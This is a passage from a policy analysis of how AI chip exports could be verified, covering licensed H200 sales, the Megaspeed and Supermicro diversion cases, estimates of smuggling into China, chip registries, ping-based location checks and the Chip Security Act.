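Few chips seem to have taken this route. In July 2026 an American official called the exports minimal. By August exports had reached about 10,000 chips each for ByteDance and Tencent, two of China's largest technology companies. These roughly 20,000 chips are only slightly more than Nvidia's average daily output of AI chips in 2026. Beijing also limited imports, so an American licence did not guarantee that the chips could enter China.

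In November, New York Times reporters looked into some of the licensed buyers. Their article also appeared in Turkish as *ABD, Nvidia çipleri için onay verdi* (Swanson, Huang and Bradsher, 2026). About two dozen companies had received licences, according to a summary in *Kínai fantomcégek jutottak Nvidia AI-chipekhez* (HardverFokusz, 2026). The offices at the addresses of two of them, New Matrix and Maginfra, were empty, and the buildings' receptionists did not know the companies.

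The reporters linked New Matrix's founder to Wise Road, a company under American sanctions. Maginfra shared patents and staff with Inspur, which the United States blacklisted in 2023 for supporting the Chinese military. These links don't prove that any chips reached a forbidden user, and a company may operate away from its registered address. But a check on buyers should find warning signs like these before BIS grants a licence.

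New Matrix also had permission to assemble H200 servers, according to Times of AI's *NYT* (2026). An assembler normally sells its servers, so even an accurate record of the licensed buyer might not show who uses the chips.

### How much the laboratory adds

The laboratory can establish with some confidence what the chips in a shipment are, and a larger sample gives more confidence. If 1% of the chips in a large shipment were more powerful than the licence allowed, a sample of 50 would miss all of them about 60% of the time, and a sample of 300 about 5% of the time.

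But the test guards against a fairly unlikely kind of cheating, since Nvidia would risk a great deal by slipping better chips into a shipment and the H200's specifications are public. Chip buyers also have less reason to want the test than oil buyers at Cushing have to want inspection. The H200 rule sets a maximum, and a Chinese buyer would be glad to receive a chip that exceeded it. The exporter pays the laboratory, so the test's reliability depends heavily on BIS's power to disqualify a laboratory.

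Laboratory tests can't show who will use the chips, which is the greater uncertainty. BIS has to rely largely on what the exporter reports, and the exporter relies on the buyer. The rule allows BIS to confirm the details by any method it considers appropriate, but American officials will find it much harder to check an office in Beijing than to test a chip in the United States.

The rule also does not create a registry. The laboratory must certify performance, but it does not have to record serial numbers that an inspector in China could later check. Recording them would cost little, since the chips are already in the laboratory, although the laboratory would have to record the whole shipment rather than a sample. If an H200 then turned up with the wrong owner, BIS could trace it to a particular licence.

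The route covers only licensed sales, so smuggled chips never reach the laboratory, and neither do chips that stay in the United States. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) reports that at least two of Nvidia's customers in California have Chinese owners, which could give China access to chips it could not import under the H200 rule.

The Bureau of Industry and Security did not design the rule as a test of treaty verification. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, said in the bureau's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The volumes are also too small to show whether laboratories could handle millions of chips a year without long delays.

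A treaty could not copy this arrangement unchanged. China would be unlikely to accept results from laboratories that must be headquartered in the United States and that no Chinese company may control. China can also close the present route by refusing imports, whatever the laboratory finds. If it then bought more chips from Huawei, fewer of its new accelerators would pass through any checkpoint the United States could run.

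## Counting chips after delivery and estimating what is missing

A registry that starts at the packaging plant tells inspectors how many chips left the factory. To learn whether any have since gone astray, inspectors have to compare that number with the chips they can find:

chips unaccounted for = chips delivered − chips found − chips scrapped

Suppose a cloud company has received 10,000 accelerators. Inspectors find 9,400 in its data centres, and the company has certificates showing that it destroyed another 350. That leaves 250 missing, which could be in a repair shop or in another country. If the company has sold chips, inspectors subtract those too and add them to the buyer's deliveries, so sales cancel out in the worldwide total.

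Nuclear inspectors keep a similar balance for uranium and plutonium, and call the remainder "material unaccounted for". Some of their material gets stuck in pipes or lost in waste, whereas chips come in whole units. A negative remainder means a company has more chips than the checkpoint recorded, so some must have bypassed it.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company founded in 2023, became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia in less than three years. By November 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion, according to Malaysian and Indonesian customs records that Bloomberg reporters examined (Cryptopolitan, *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*, 2025). Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) notes that Nvidia's staff catalogued servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs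 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has reported any scrapped chips, so about 50,000 GPUs are unaccounted for.

Epoch AI assumes that about 80% of these are B200s, which would make them equivalent to 111,000 H100s. That is slightly more than Barnett's upper estimate of the number needed to train a leading model.

There are several possible innocent explanations, one of which is that the chips are in storage. Megaspeed made most of its purchases in the six weeks before 15 May 2025, when an American permit system for the region was due to start, so it could easily have bought chips faster than it could build data centres. Nvidia said it had also inspected warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China, but it would not say whether the number of chips in storage matched the number unaccounted for.

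The two counts may also cover different dates. Customs records show another batch arriving in November 2025, perhaps after Nvidia's staff had made their list. Servers that entered Malaysia and later moved to Indonesia could appear in both countries' import records, making the total too high. The inventory also converts whole racks into GPUs, so a conversion error could create a false gap.

A separate balance for each model would be more useful than one for all GPUs. Cryptopolitan reports that more than half of the imports were Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, but that Nvidia's teams saw only a few thousand of these in the data centres. If "more than half" means more than 68,000 chips, fewer than 68,000 were of other types, so the catalogue of 86,000 must include at least 18,000 Blackwells, which is more than a few thousand. The figures fit better if "more than half"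 refers to the value of the imports. Most of the missing chips would then be Blackwells, which are the newest and the most likely to still be in their boxes, but also the most attractive to smugglers.

Nvidia said in mid-November 2025 that the chips were where they should be, and a month later that it had identified "substantially" all of them. Megaspeed says it complies with American export controls. A year and a half after most of the purchases, the company was still arranging a full count. In November 2026 it hired a law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, according to AFP's *Megaspeed says probing chip export practices after Nvidia scandal* (2026).

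On 23 November 2026 the US Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six companies it regards as affiliates to its Entity List, a trade blacklist. American firms now need a licence to sell them anything, and officials usually refuse. In its rule, the department cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any had occurred, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out. The US Justice Department has opened a criminal inquiry. Singapore is also investigating, though it released Megaspeed's former chief executive after finding no basis for prosecution, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026).

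An export-control agency can therefore act on a suspicious balance without first explaining it, but treaty inspectors would find this much harder. If they announced that a government had 50,000 chips unaccounted for, and the government replied that the chips were in a warehouse, the other parties would expect someone to inspect the warehouse.

### The world's balance

Koopmanschap and Barten report Epoch AI's figures as 20.2 million leading AI chips in the world and 15.7 million with a known owner. The figures are probably in H100-equivalents (H100e), since Epoch AI describes 660,000 H100e as roughly 3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, which implies a total of about 22 million H100e. The unit matters for planning inspections, because the 4.5 million H100e with no known owner would be only about 2 million chips if they were all B200s.

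Chips can have a known owner without anyone having seen them. Epoch AI uses the largest cloud companies' shares of Nvidia's data centre revenue to estimate their purchases, checks the estimates against the companies' capital spending, and allows for the lower prices they pay. This is a sensible way to study the market, but it relies on financial data and doesn't locate the chips. If inspectors counted only the chips in Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres as found, about 17 million H100e would be unaccounted for.

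Most of the 4.5 million H100e with no known owner are presumably in ordinary use at smaller cloud companies, universities, banks and government agencies. Ownership is much better known for the five largest American owners than for everybody else. Their 71% share comes to about 14.3 million H100e. If that estimate and the 15.7 million refer to the same date, everybody else owns about 5.9 million, of which Epoch AI can name the owner of only 1.4 million.

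A 1% error in the world total would be about 200,000 H100e, twice Barnett's upper estimate of the number needed to train a leading model. The same compute in B200s would fill about 11,000 eight-chip servers, worth about $5.6 billion. Running, the servers would draw more than 150 megawatts, not counting cooling. Switched off, they would draw no power and take up about as much space as 14,000 barrels of oil.

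The error in the remainder is larger still, because it combines the errors in both counts. Suppose inspectors know the number delivered and the number found to within 1% each. If the two errors are unrelated, the remainder is uncertain by

√(202,000² + 157,000²) ≈ 256,000 H100e.

A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100e would be well within that margin. Scrap adds to the difficulty because a cheat could report working chips as broken. If 2% of the world's chips broke in a year, their owners would discard about 400,000 H100e. Inspectors would therefore have to certify scrap at every data centre as well as at the factory.

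World totals are therefore too rough to reveal a hidden cluster. They can still show inspectors which groups of owners they know least about.

### Estimating how many chips reached China

Epoch AI has made the most detailed public estimate of chips smuggled to China. It covers chips physically moved into the country up to the end of 2025, but not those that Chinese customers rent abroad. A smuggled chip has to leave the legitimate supply chain and then reach a buyer in China, so Epoch AI estimated the total separately at each of these points.

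The first estimate starts with a database of alleged diversions, taken from indictments and news investigations. The alleged diversions total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Megaspeed and a case involving the server maker Supermicro account for almost 90% of the computing power, so the total depends heavily on two sets of unproven allegations.

Epoch AI allows for this by assuming that between none and all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips went to China, and between half and all of the Supermicro servers. It then assumes that about 80% of what the sources allege is accurate. Finally, it allows for undetected smuggling. Its middle assumption is that 25% of smuggling is detected, with a 90% interval of 10% to 80% in the main text, though a note gives 10% to 60%.

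A rough calculation shows how much the estimate depends on that assumption. At the middle of each range, Supermicro contributes about 106,000 H100e, Megaspeed 55,000 and the smaller cases 30,000, for a total of 191,000. Taking 80% of that leaves about 153,000. If this is a quarter of all smuggling, the true total is about 610,000. Epoch AI's simulation, which draws each uncertain value at random many times, gives a median of 530,000 and a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. In the rough calculation, changing only the detection rate from 80% to 10% moves the answer from about 190,000 to 1.5 million, so the detection rate could account for nearly all of the uncertainty.

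There is little direct evidence for the 25% detection rate. Epoch AI chose it partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, for which it cites detection rates of 25% and 33%. It expects detection to be higher than for some other illegal trades because catching a repeat smuggler also reveals earlier shipments. That seems reasonable, but chip smuggling is only a few years old, and investigations often take years to become public.

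The second estimate is based on the number of sellers in China, where selling these chips is legal and sellers have to be visible enough to attract customers. Wall Street Journal reporters found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and New York Times reporters found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips. Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells in a year, which it puts at about 200 to 12,000. It then adds chips that buyers import without using these sellers. For example, 75 sellers with 1,600 chips each would sell 120,000 a year. If they had 82% of the trade, Epoch AI's middle assumption, the total would be about 146,000.

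The model allows for larger sellers between April and July 2025, when the United States blocked sales of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia designed for China. The Financial Times reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips in those months. This second method gives a median estimate of 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI combines the two and reaches a median of 660,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Smuggled chips would supply about a third of all AI computing power in China at the median, and more than half at the top of the interval.

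The combined interval is narrower than either of the separate ones, which would be justified if the two methods made unrelated errors. But five of the alleged cases appear in both sets of evidence, and both sets rely on what journalists managed to find, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat wider than the published interval.

Two earlier estimates were lower. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, covered 2024. Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk extended their work to 2025. Epoch AI compares the three by their middle estimates:

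| Period | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS: 136,000 chips, 103,000 H100e | 169,000 chips, 159,000 H100e |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk: 216,000 chips, 312,000 H100e | 280,000 chips, 480,000 H100e |
| Both years | 378,000 chips, 452,000 H100e | 466,000 chips, 663,000 H100e |

The estimates for the two years differ by less than a quarter in the number of chips, but by almost half in computing power. Epoch AI thinks more of the chips smuggled in 2024 were H100s and H200s rather than older A100s, and more of those smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells. A verifier would therefore need to know which types of chips had disappeared as well as how many.

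The agreement between the three estimates is weaker evidence than it looks. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took the structure and several assumptions of its resale model from CNAS. A mistake in the CNAS model could therefore have passed into all three.

### Comparing two countries' customs records

Analysts can use trade statistics to check for smuggling even when no one is caught. When a server crosses a border legally, both the exporting and importing countries record it, so their figures should roughly agree. In September 2026 Epoch AI compared the two countries' figures for servers going from Malaysia to China. For 2024 and 2025, China's recorded imports were $3.2 billion higher than Malaysia's recorded exports, which Epoch AI considers consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

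Smuggling could produce such a gap. Malaysia is under American pressure to stop these shipments, so a smuggler has a reason to hide them from Malaysian customs officers. The importer has less to fear in China and may declare the same goods truthfully.

If the whole $3.2 billion gap were eight-chip B200 servers at $500,000 each, it would represent about 6,400 servers, or 115,000 H100e. Black-market prices can be 50% higher or even double, which would reduce the number. Either way, the trade gap could account for only part of Epoch AI's 660,000. Adding the two figures together would be a mistake, because many servers may be in both.

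The gap could also have innocent causes. Import values usually include freight and insurance, while export values do not, but this would explain only a small part of the gap. Goods that travel through a third place might explain a larger part. If a factory in Malaysia ships a server to Hong Kong and a trader there sends it on to mainland China, Malaysia may record an export to Hong Kong and China may record an import from Malaysia.

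Customs categories are also broad. TrendForce notes that the codes alone do not clearly distinguish an AI server from a basic laptop. Trade data are therefore more useful for deciding where to investigate than for counting chips.

Even accurate records may cover only part of a shipment's route. When Singapore investigated servers sent to Malaysia in early 2025, its minister K. Shanmugam said Malaysia might have been the final destination or only a stop, according to Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025). Singapore asked Malaysia and the United States to help it find out. In November 2026, Malaysia was investigating a similar question about hardware imported by a Megaspeed subsidiary, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

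*Covert Compute*, by the investigative research group C4ADS (2026), looks for individual transactions instead. Its researchers searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, for $1.7 million. They also used trade data to identify 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

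At about $30,000 a chip, the average price the universities paid, those shipments would contain about 450 chips. Together with the university purchases, that is about 0.1% of the number Epoch AI thinks smugglers moved in 2024 and 2025. Both figures could be right, because C4ADS counted only chips that the documents mention explicitly, and it says its totals almost certainly understate the trade. Its evidence for each chip is much firmer than Epoch AI's, but it doesn't show how large the rest of the trade is.

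### The Supermicro case

In March 2026 American prosecutors announced the arrest of a co-founder of Supermicro, a large American server maker. They accuse him of a scheme to send $2.5 billion of the company's servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia. He has pleaded not guilty, according to Gerut (2026), in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*. As of May 2026, prosecutors had not charged Supermicro itself. The company was conducting an internal investigation and had received two subpoenas from the American financial regulator.

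The $2.5 billion of servers went to the Southeast Asian company, but it is less certain how many reached China. Epoch AI notes that prosecutors explicitly claim in the indictment that only $510 million of servers, shipped in April and May 2025, did so, although other passages suggest they believe most of the servers went there. The full $2.5 billion would be about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100e.

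Prosecutors did not name the Southeast Asian company. US officials suspect a Bangkok firm that is important to Thailand's national AI programme, and believe that the Chinese technology company Alibaba was one of several final customers, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026). The firm appears to be separate from Megaspeed, so the two cases probably concern different chips.

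Supermicro is closer to the start of the supply chain after packaging than most companies in these investigations. Verification schemes often treat large, well-known manufacturers as reliable sources of records. If the charges are true, a senior person at Supermicro helped arrange the diversion, so inspectors would need to check the company's sales records against those of its suppliers and customers.

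### Where the chips went missing

The Nvidia chips in these cases had already passed through the packaging plants, the narrowest part of the supply chain, so a complete count there would have included them. They went missing later, among server makers, resellers and cloud companies. According to Epoch AI, all the known cases of diversion went through middlemen. The main known case of diversion before packaging is Huawei's purchase of unpackaged dies from TSMC through another company.

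Nvidia sells most of its data centre chips to final users through other firms. Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* also explains that a single accelerator is much harder to trace once it is inside a server. A more accurate count at the factory would not help with either problem, because it would improve the count of chips delivered but not the count of chips found.

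Some diverted chips had not yet crossed a border when their seller lost track of them. Hao Global agreed to buy more than 7,000 H100s and H200s from Lenovo for around $160 million, according to a plea agreement described by The Wire China. Lenovo calls this a standard sale within the United States to a customer who falsified its identity and paperwork, and nothing in the court documents suggests that Lenovo took part in the smuggling. About 1,800 of the chips are thought to have reached China. A customs checkpoint would have had no reason to examine the original sale.

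### What a registry would have caught

A registry could have made the dispute over Megaspeed much shorter. American and Singaporean officials inspected the company in person in June 2025. Suppose they had brought a list of 136,000 serial numbers and asked to see ten chips chosen at random. If 50,000 of the chips had been missing, the chance that all ten were present would have been about 1%. If the chips were in a warehouse, staff could have opened the boxes for the officials.

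Nvidia and the server makers presumably have most of the serial numbers already. But in May 2025, about a year after its investigation began, the US Commerce Department had to ask Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, according to TechPowerUp's *U.S. Departments of Commerce and Justice Issue Rare Joint-Statement*. A registry would have given officials these records from the start. With the draft treaty's 90-day updates, Megaspeed's rush of purchases would have appeared in the registry by mid-August 2025 at the latest.

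A registry could also flag suspicious purchases before anyone visited a site. The 50,000 missing chips would need roughly 80 megawatts of electricity for their servers alone. If a company registered that many chips at sites without enough power, a computer could detect the mismatch within minutes. The same test might have caught the Supermicro servers, since prosecutors say the Southeast Asian company had no capacity to store or use so many. In both cases, the buyer had more chips than it could plausibly run. Together, the two cases make up most of the smuggling alleged in public, so even a simple check on large buyers could be very useful.

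Disagreement within the government also held up the authorities, and a registry would not have settled it. *US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that four American government departments had wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List for months, but the decision lay with the Commerce Department. Nvidia says it stopped selling to the company in June 2025, 17 months before the listing.

The registry would also have done less about buyers who lie. Hao Global could have entered a false user and location, just as it gave Lenovo false papers. The registry would have helped only if somebody had then visited the declared address. But even a false entry would have identified the last recorded holder, who would have had to explain where the chips were.

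Small shipments would be the hardest to catch. The 50 that C4ADS found had an average value of $268,000, or about nine chips at $30,000 each. Many would have been below the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100e. A registry with that limit could stop one company from quietly collecting 50,000 chips but still miss a trade by hundreds of small sellers. How much this matters depends on which kind of smuggling moves more chips. The evidence on that is poor because large cases are more likely to attract investigators.

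### Chips sold before the registry opened

A new registry would also have to cover the millions of accelerators already in use. The five largest American owners could probably register theirs from their own inventories within the draft treaty's 120 days. For the rest, inspectors could start from the invoices of Nvidia, the server makers and the distributors, and ask each buyer where its chips had gone. Some of those buyers will have closed, merged or sold their machines without keeping a record.

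Chips already smuggled into China would be especially hard to count. If Epoch AI's median estimate is right, any agreement that included China would begin with about 660,000 H100e whose owners had good reason not to declare them. An honest declaration could lead American investigators to the owner's suppliers and cut off the source of new chips. China and the United States might have to agree that nobody would use the first declarations as evidence in export-control cases. American prosecutors would dislike that, because it would protect smugglers they have spent years pursuing. But without such an agreement, the first count would probably be wrong by several times the number of chips needed to train a leading model.

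## Checking where chips are after they leave the checkpoint

A registry entry made at the packaging plant still describes a chip accurately after its owner moves it, but no longer shows where it is. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, writes in *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (AI Frontiers) that BIS has no reliable way to know where chips end up after export. Governments therefore need a check they can repeat cheaply for as long as the chip works, including in countries where they have few inspectors.

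Avellar and Grunewald separate three things to verify: where a chip is, who has access to it and what they use it for. The methods below deal almost entirely with location, so they would not reveal remote use.

### Timing an answer

Ping-based location verification limits where a chip can be by timing its answer to a signal from a server at a known place. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, found the approach less precise than satellite positioning (GPS) but harder to falsify. GPS signals are also weak indoors, where the chips are. A check has five steps:

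1. The verifier sets up trusted servers at known places, preferably near the data centres.
2. A server sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number, as in the registry's identity check, and sends it back.
4. The server stops the clock and checks the signature.
5. The verifier converts the time into a maximum distance and compares it with the chip's declared location.

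The random number stops a cheat from preparing the answer in advance.

The chip's maximum distance from the server is half the round-trip time multiplied by the speed of the signal. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If the answer takes 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled for at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within 5 × 300 = 1,500 km of the server.

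Light travels more slowly in optical fibre, at about 200 km per millisecond, which gives a limit of 1,000 km. The chip is usually closer still, because cables bend and network equipment adds delay. The 1,500 km limit holds whatever route the signal took, but a verifier who uses the 1,000 km limit assumes that the signal had no faster route than fibre, and radio signals travel through air at almost the full speed of light.

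The chip also needs time to sign. If signing takes 2 milliseconds, the signal travelled for only 8, and the limit falls to 1,200 km. The verifier can subtract those 2 milliseconds only if nobody can make the chip sign faster.

Suppose a server in Singapore is checking a chip that should be just across the border in Malaysia. Hainan, the nearest large Chinese territory, is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so an answer from there would take at least 13 milliseconds. An answer in 10 milliseconds therefore rules out China, but not Bangkok or Jakarta, which are both within 1,500 km. An answer in 2 milliseconds would mean the chip is within 300 km, which excludes both cities.

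Hanoi is less than 200 km from the Chinese border. If a chip took 10 milliseconds to answer a server there, it could be in any of several Chinese provinces. The answer would have to arrive in about a millisecond to rule out China, which leaves very little time for signing and for network equipment. Pings are therefore much better at showing that a chip is outside China when it is in Malaysia than when it is in northern Vietnam.

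A chip in the right building may answer slowly because the network is busy, so the verifier would try again after a slow answer, perhaps from another server. Delay can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer.

A fast answer shows only that the key was within a certain distance at a certain moment. If somebody has extracted the key, the chip may be elsewhere. The verifier also has to trust the servers and the chip's software, and under a treaty both sides would have to trust them.

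Even a perfect location check only places a chip somewhere within a circle on a map. That is enough for an export agency that mainly needs to know whether the chip is in China. Treaty inspectors would still have to visit to learn whether 20,000 chips are in one monitored building or spread over six unmonitored ones.

### Comparing pings with visits

*Tracking AI Chips*, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares five main ways to check a chip's location: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation. Geolocation includes GPS, pings and topology-based methods, which estimate a chip's position from the networks it connects to. Feldgoise described the findings to Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?*

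The researchers judged each method on whether it is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In their view, only physical inspections and pings currently meet all four criteria. The other methods all fall short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy. The researchers recommend that BIS initially let companies use any method that meets the criteria.

They then compared the two methods that passed, pings and physical inspections, in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. For each scenario, they modelled each method's cost and how many diverted chips it could be expected to detect. Pings detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections in every scenario.

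A rough calculation suggests that pings can check chips for much less money than inspections. IAPS estimated that a software-only scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. If an overseas inspection cost $20,000, $1 million would pay for 50 visits. If exported chips were at 1,000 sites, inspectors could visit 5% of the sites once, while the servers could query every connected chip each day. IAPS's estimate may be too low for a system that has to withstand serious attacks, but pings would still look cheap if they cost ten times as much.

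The CSET result is about detections per dollar, a sensible measure for an agency with a small budget, but it doesn't show which method finds more chips in total. If pings found 100 diverted chips for $1 million and inspections found 1,000 for $20 million, pings would find twice as many chips per dollar but 900 fewer overall. A government that feared a secret cluster might gladly pay the $20 million.

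The ranking survives large changes in the figures that the researchers varied. But all the scenarios come from one model, so any mistake in how it represents cheating would affect every one of them, however many there are.

The study is about export controls, too. Feldgoise says that BIS can't expect to prevent all smuggling and should aim to detect and disrupt large rings. Location checks would help by flagging chips that are not where they should be and making smugglers spend money on evasion. He says no one can know how much smuggling this would deter. A method secure enough for BIS might not be secure enough against the governments that treaty inspectors would face.

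Feldgoise adds that pings have "serious limitations" and recommends supplementing them with physical inspections, especially for following up. Pings take little effort and can clear most of the chips that are running where they should be, so inspectors can spend their time on the rest.

Another check has nearby systems regularly confirm one another's presence, as an industry source describes in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*. Removing one server would break the pattern, so a thief would have to move the whole group. This method reveals less about the customer than an absolute position would. But the largest alleged diversions involved thousands of servers, which could keep confirming one another's presence in a new country.

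### What the Chip Security Act would require

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. As CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* explains, it would require exporters to fit advanced AI chips with "chip security mechanisms" and to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes that text and compares its deadlines with the original ones:

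| Requirement | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Security mechanisms on exported chips | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Rule on reporting failed checks and tampering | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| Adoption of stronger mechanisms | Mandatory if appropriate | Optional, up to two years after the assessment |

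If the March version became law in December 2026, the first mechanisms would be due by December 2027, and stronger ones might not arrive until the end of 2030. The Commerce Department could act before these deadlines. The delay matters because Nvidia's output is roughly doubling each year.

The Act would let the Commerce Department choose the mechanism, which could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, so pings aren't required. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as inspections of facilities, statements by companies and ping-based signals. These differ greatly in strength. A company's statement that its chips are where they should be would have added little in the case of Megaspeed, which already says it complies with American rules.

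The requirement covers only chips that companies export or transfer abroad, so a treaty would need a separate requirement for chips that stay in the United States.

The clause that could help a treaty more than the rest of the Act lets the Commerce Department record the location and end user of every exported advanced chip. This record would be close to a registry of American exports. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, argues that keeping it should be mandatory because it could later be used to verify a treaty. It would also make pings more useful immediately, because a verifier can notice that a chip has stopped responding only if the verifier knows the chip exists. IAPS likewise recommends combining pings with a central registry.

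### Supporters, industry and Nvidia

Supporters say the technology is ready. In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary for the Heritage Foundation, Dorsey (2026) points out that developers have demonstrated delay-based checks on H100s. A demonstration shows that the method can work on cooperative hardware, but it is weaker evidence of how the method would perform on a million chips whose owners may not cooperate.

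In response to fears of spying, the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group, says that ping software would confirm only a chip's approximate region and would not reveal the models or data on it. Nvidia and data centre operators already collect more revealing information, such as power use and temperature. The group also defends the option of on-site audits, which would suit data centres with no internet connection.

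The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, opposes the bill. In July 2025 it and the technology lobby group TechNet asked the House committee to reconsider the "burdensome" requirements and review their feasibility before legislating, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. In March 2026 the association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

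Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects more broadly that a chip's location does not show who is using it. This is right, but it is a weak reason not to collect any location data, because a chip that has moved to Shenzhen is a problem whoever is using it. The article also argues that real-time tracking is infeasible at scale, but pinging each chip every few days would be enough.

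Nvidia seems to have taken different positions in public and in private. It long resisted tighter controls. According to Transformer, it worried that foreign customers would trust its products less if they thought the chips had back doors or tracking, and would buy elsewhere. But Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the Act, says Nvidia staff told him during technical discussions that they could implement the measures. The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about his account, according to Newsroom America.

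On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would voluntarily require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies the identity and location of its chips for BIS audits (IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026)). Nvidia will also keep checking customers' sites after shipment. According to Stanciuc's *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (2026), the tool covers more than 100,000 data centre GPUs. That is about six days of Nvidia's 2026 output.

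The new requirement would have applied to Megaspeed, a Singapore neocloud, but not to Hao Global, which bought its chips from Lenovo inside the United States. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that Fleet Intelligence could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling. The tool is useful for clearing honest customers who run it, but its value against dishonest ones depends on how hard it is to falsify and on what Nvidia does when a customer's chips disappear from it.

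### The defence bill

Supporters of the Chip Security Act hope to pass it as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. In July 2026, lawmakers moved to add three measures on exports to China, including the Chip Security Act, and Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

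Bills to restrict China's access to chips became more likely to pass in November after news of a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a suspected Chinese intelligence agent, according to lawmakers and advocates in Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026). On 3 December Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, but said the company had complied with export controls (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026).

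The same day, the committee's chair, Tim Scott, signalled support for the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Negotiators expected to release the final text in December. As of 5 December, the Act was not law, and its final wording could still differ from the March version.

Foster plans to go further in 2027 with a bill that would require advanced GPUs to have a licence to operate, which would be verified before a chip could connect. Pings can only show that a chip has stopped responding. A licensing system might also stop the chip from working, which would make it far less attractive to smugglers. But the owner would then depend on whoever issued the licences, and that dependence is what worries foreign customers.

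### How much notice to give

The March version of the Act mentions "periodic" on-site audits. Rehman objects that data centre operators who know the date can move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrive, and wants visits to be random or at very short notice. Nuclear inspectors make such visits alongside scheduled ones. The word "periodic" allows random visits but does not require them, which would leave much to the Commerce Department.

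How much this matters depends on the type of cheating. A scheduled annual audit would catch a smuggler who had sold 5,000 servers to buyers in China, because the smuggler couldn't get them back in time and couldn't substitute borrowed ones if the inspectors brought a list of serial numbers. However, a shell company might have vanished before the audit.

An annual audit on a known date would miss a company or government that lends its chips to a secret project for ten months and returns them in time. If inspectors instead had a one-in-twelve chance of arriving in any given month, they would still make one visit a year on average, but they would have a 58% chance of detecting a ten-month diversion, because the chance of no visit in that time is (11/12)^10, or about 42%. They would have only a 23% chance of detecting a three-month diversion.

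Unannounced visits are therefore more valuable for a treaty than for export controls, but harder to get, because a state would have to admit foreign officials on a few hours' notice to buildings that might hold its best models. Pings could reduce the number of visits. If the servers queried chips at random times and checked that they answered from the right area, a ten-month absence would show up long before the next audit.

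### When a chip does not answer

A chip can't answer a ping if it is in a box, broken, switched off or in a data centre with no outside connection. A smuggler can keep a diverted chip offline, so the verifier learns most about the chips that cause the least concern.

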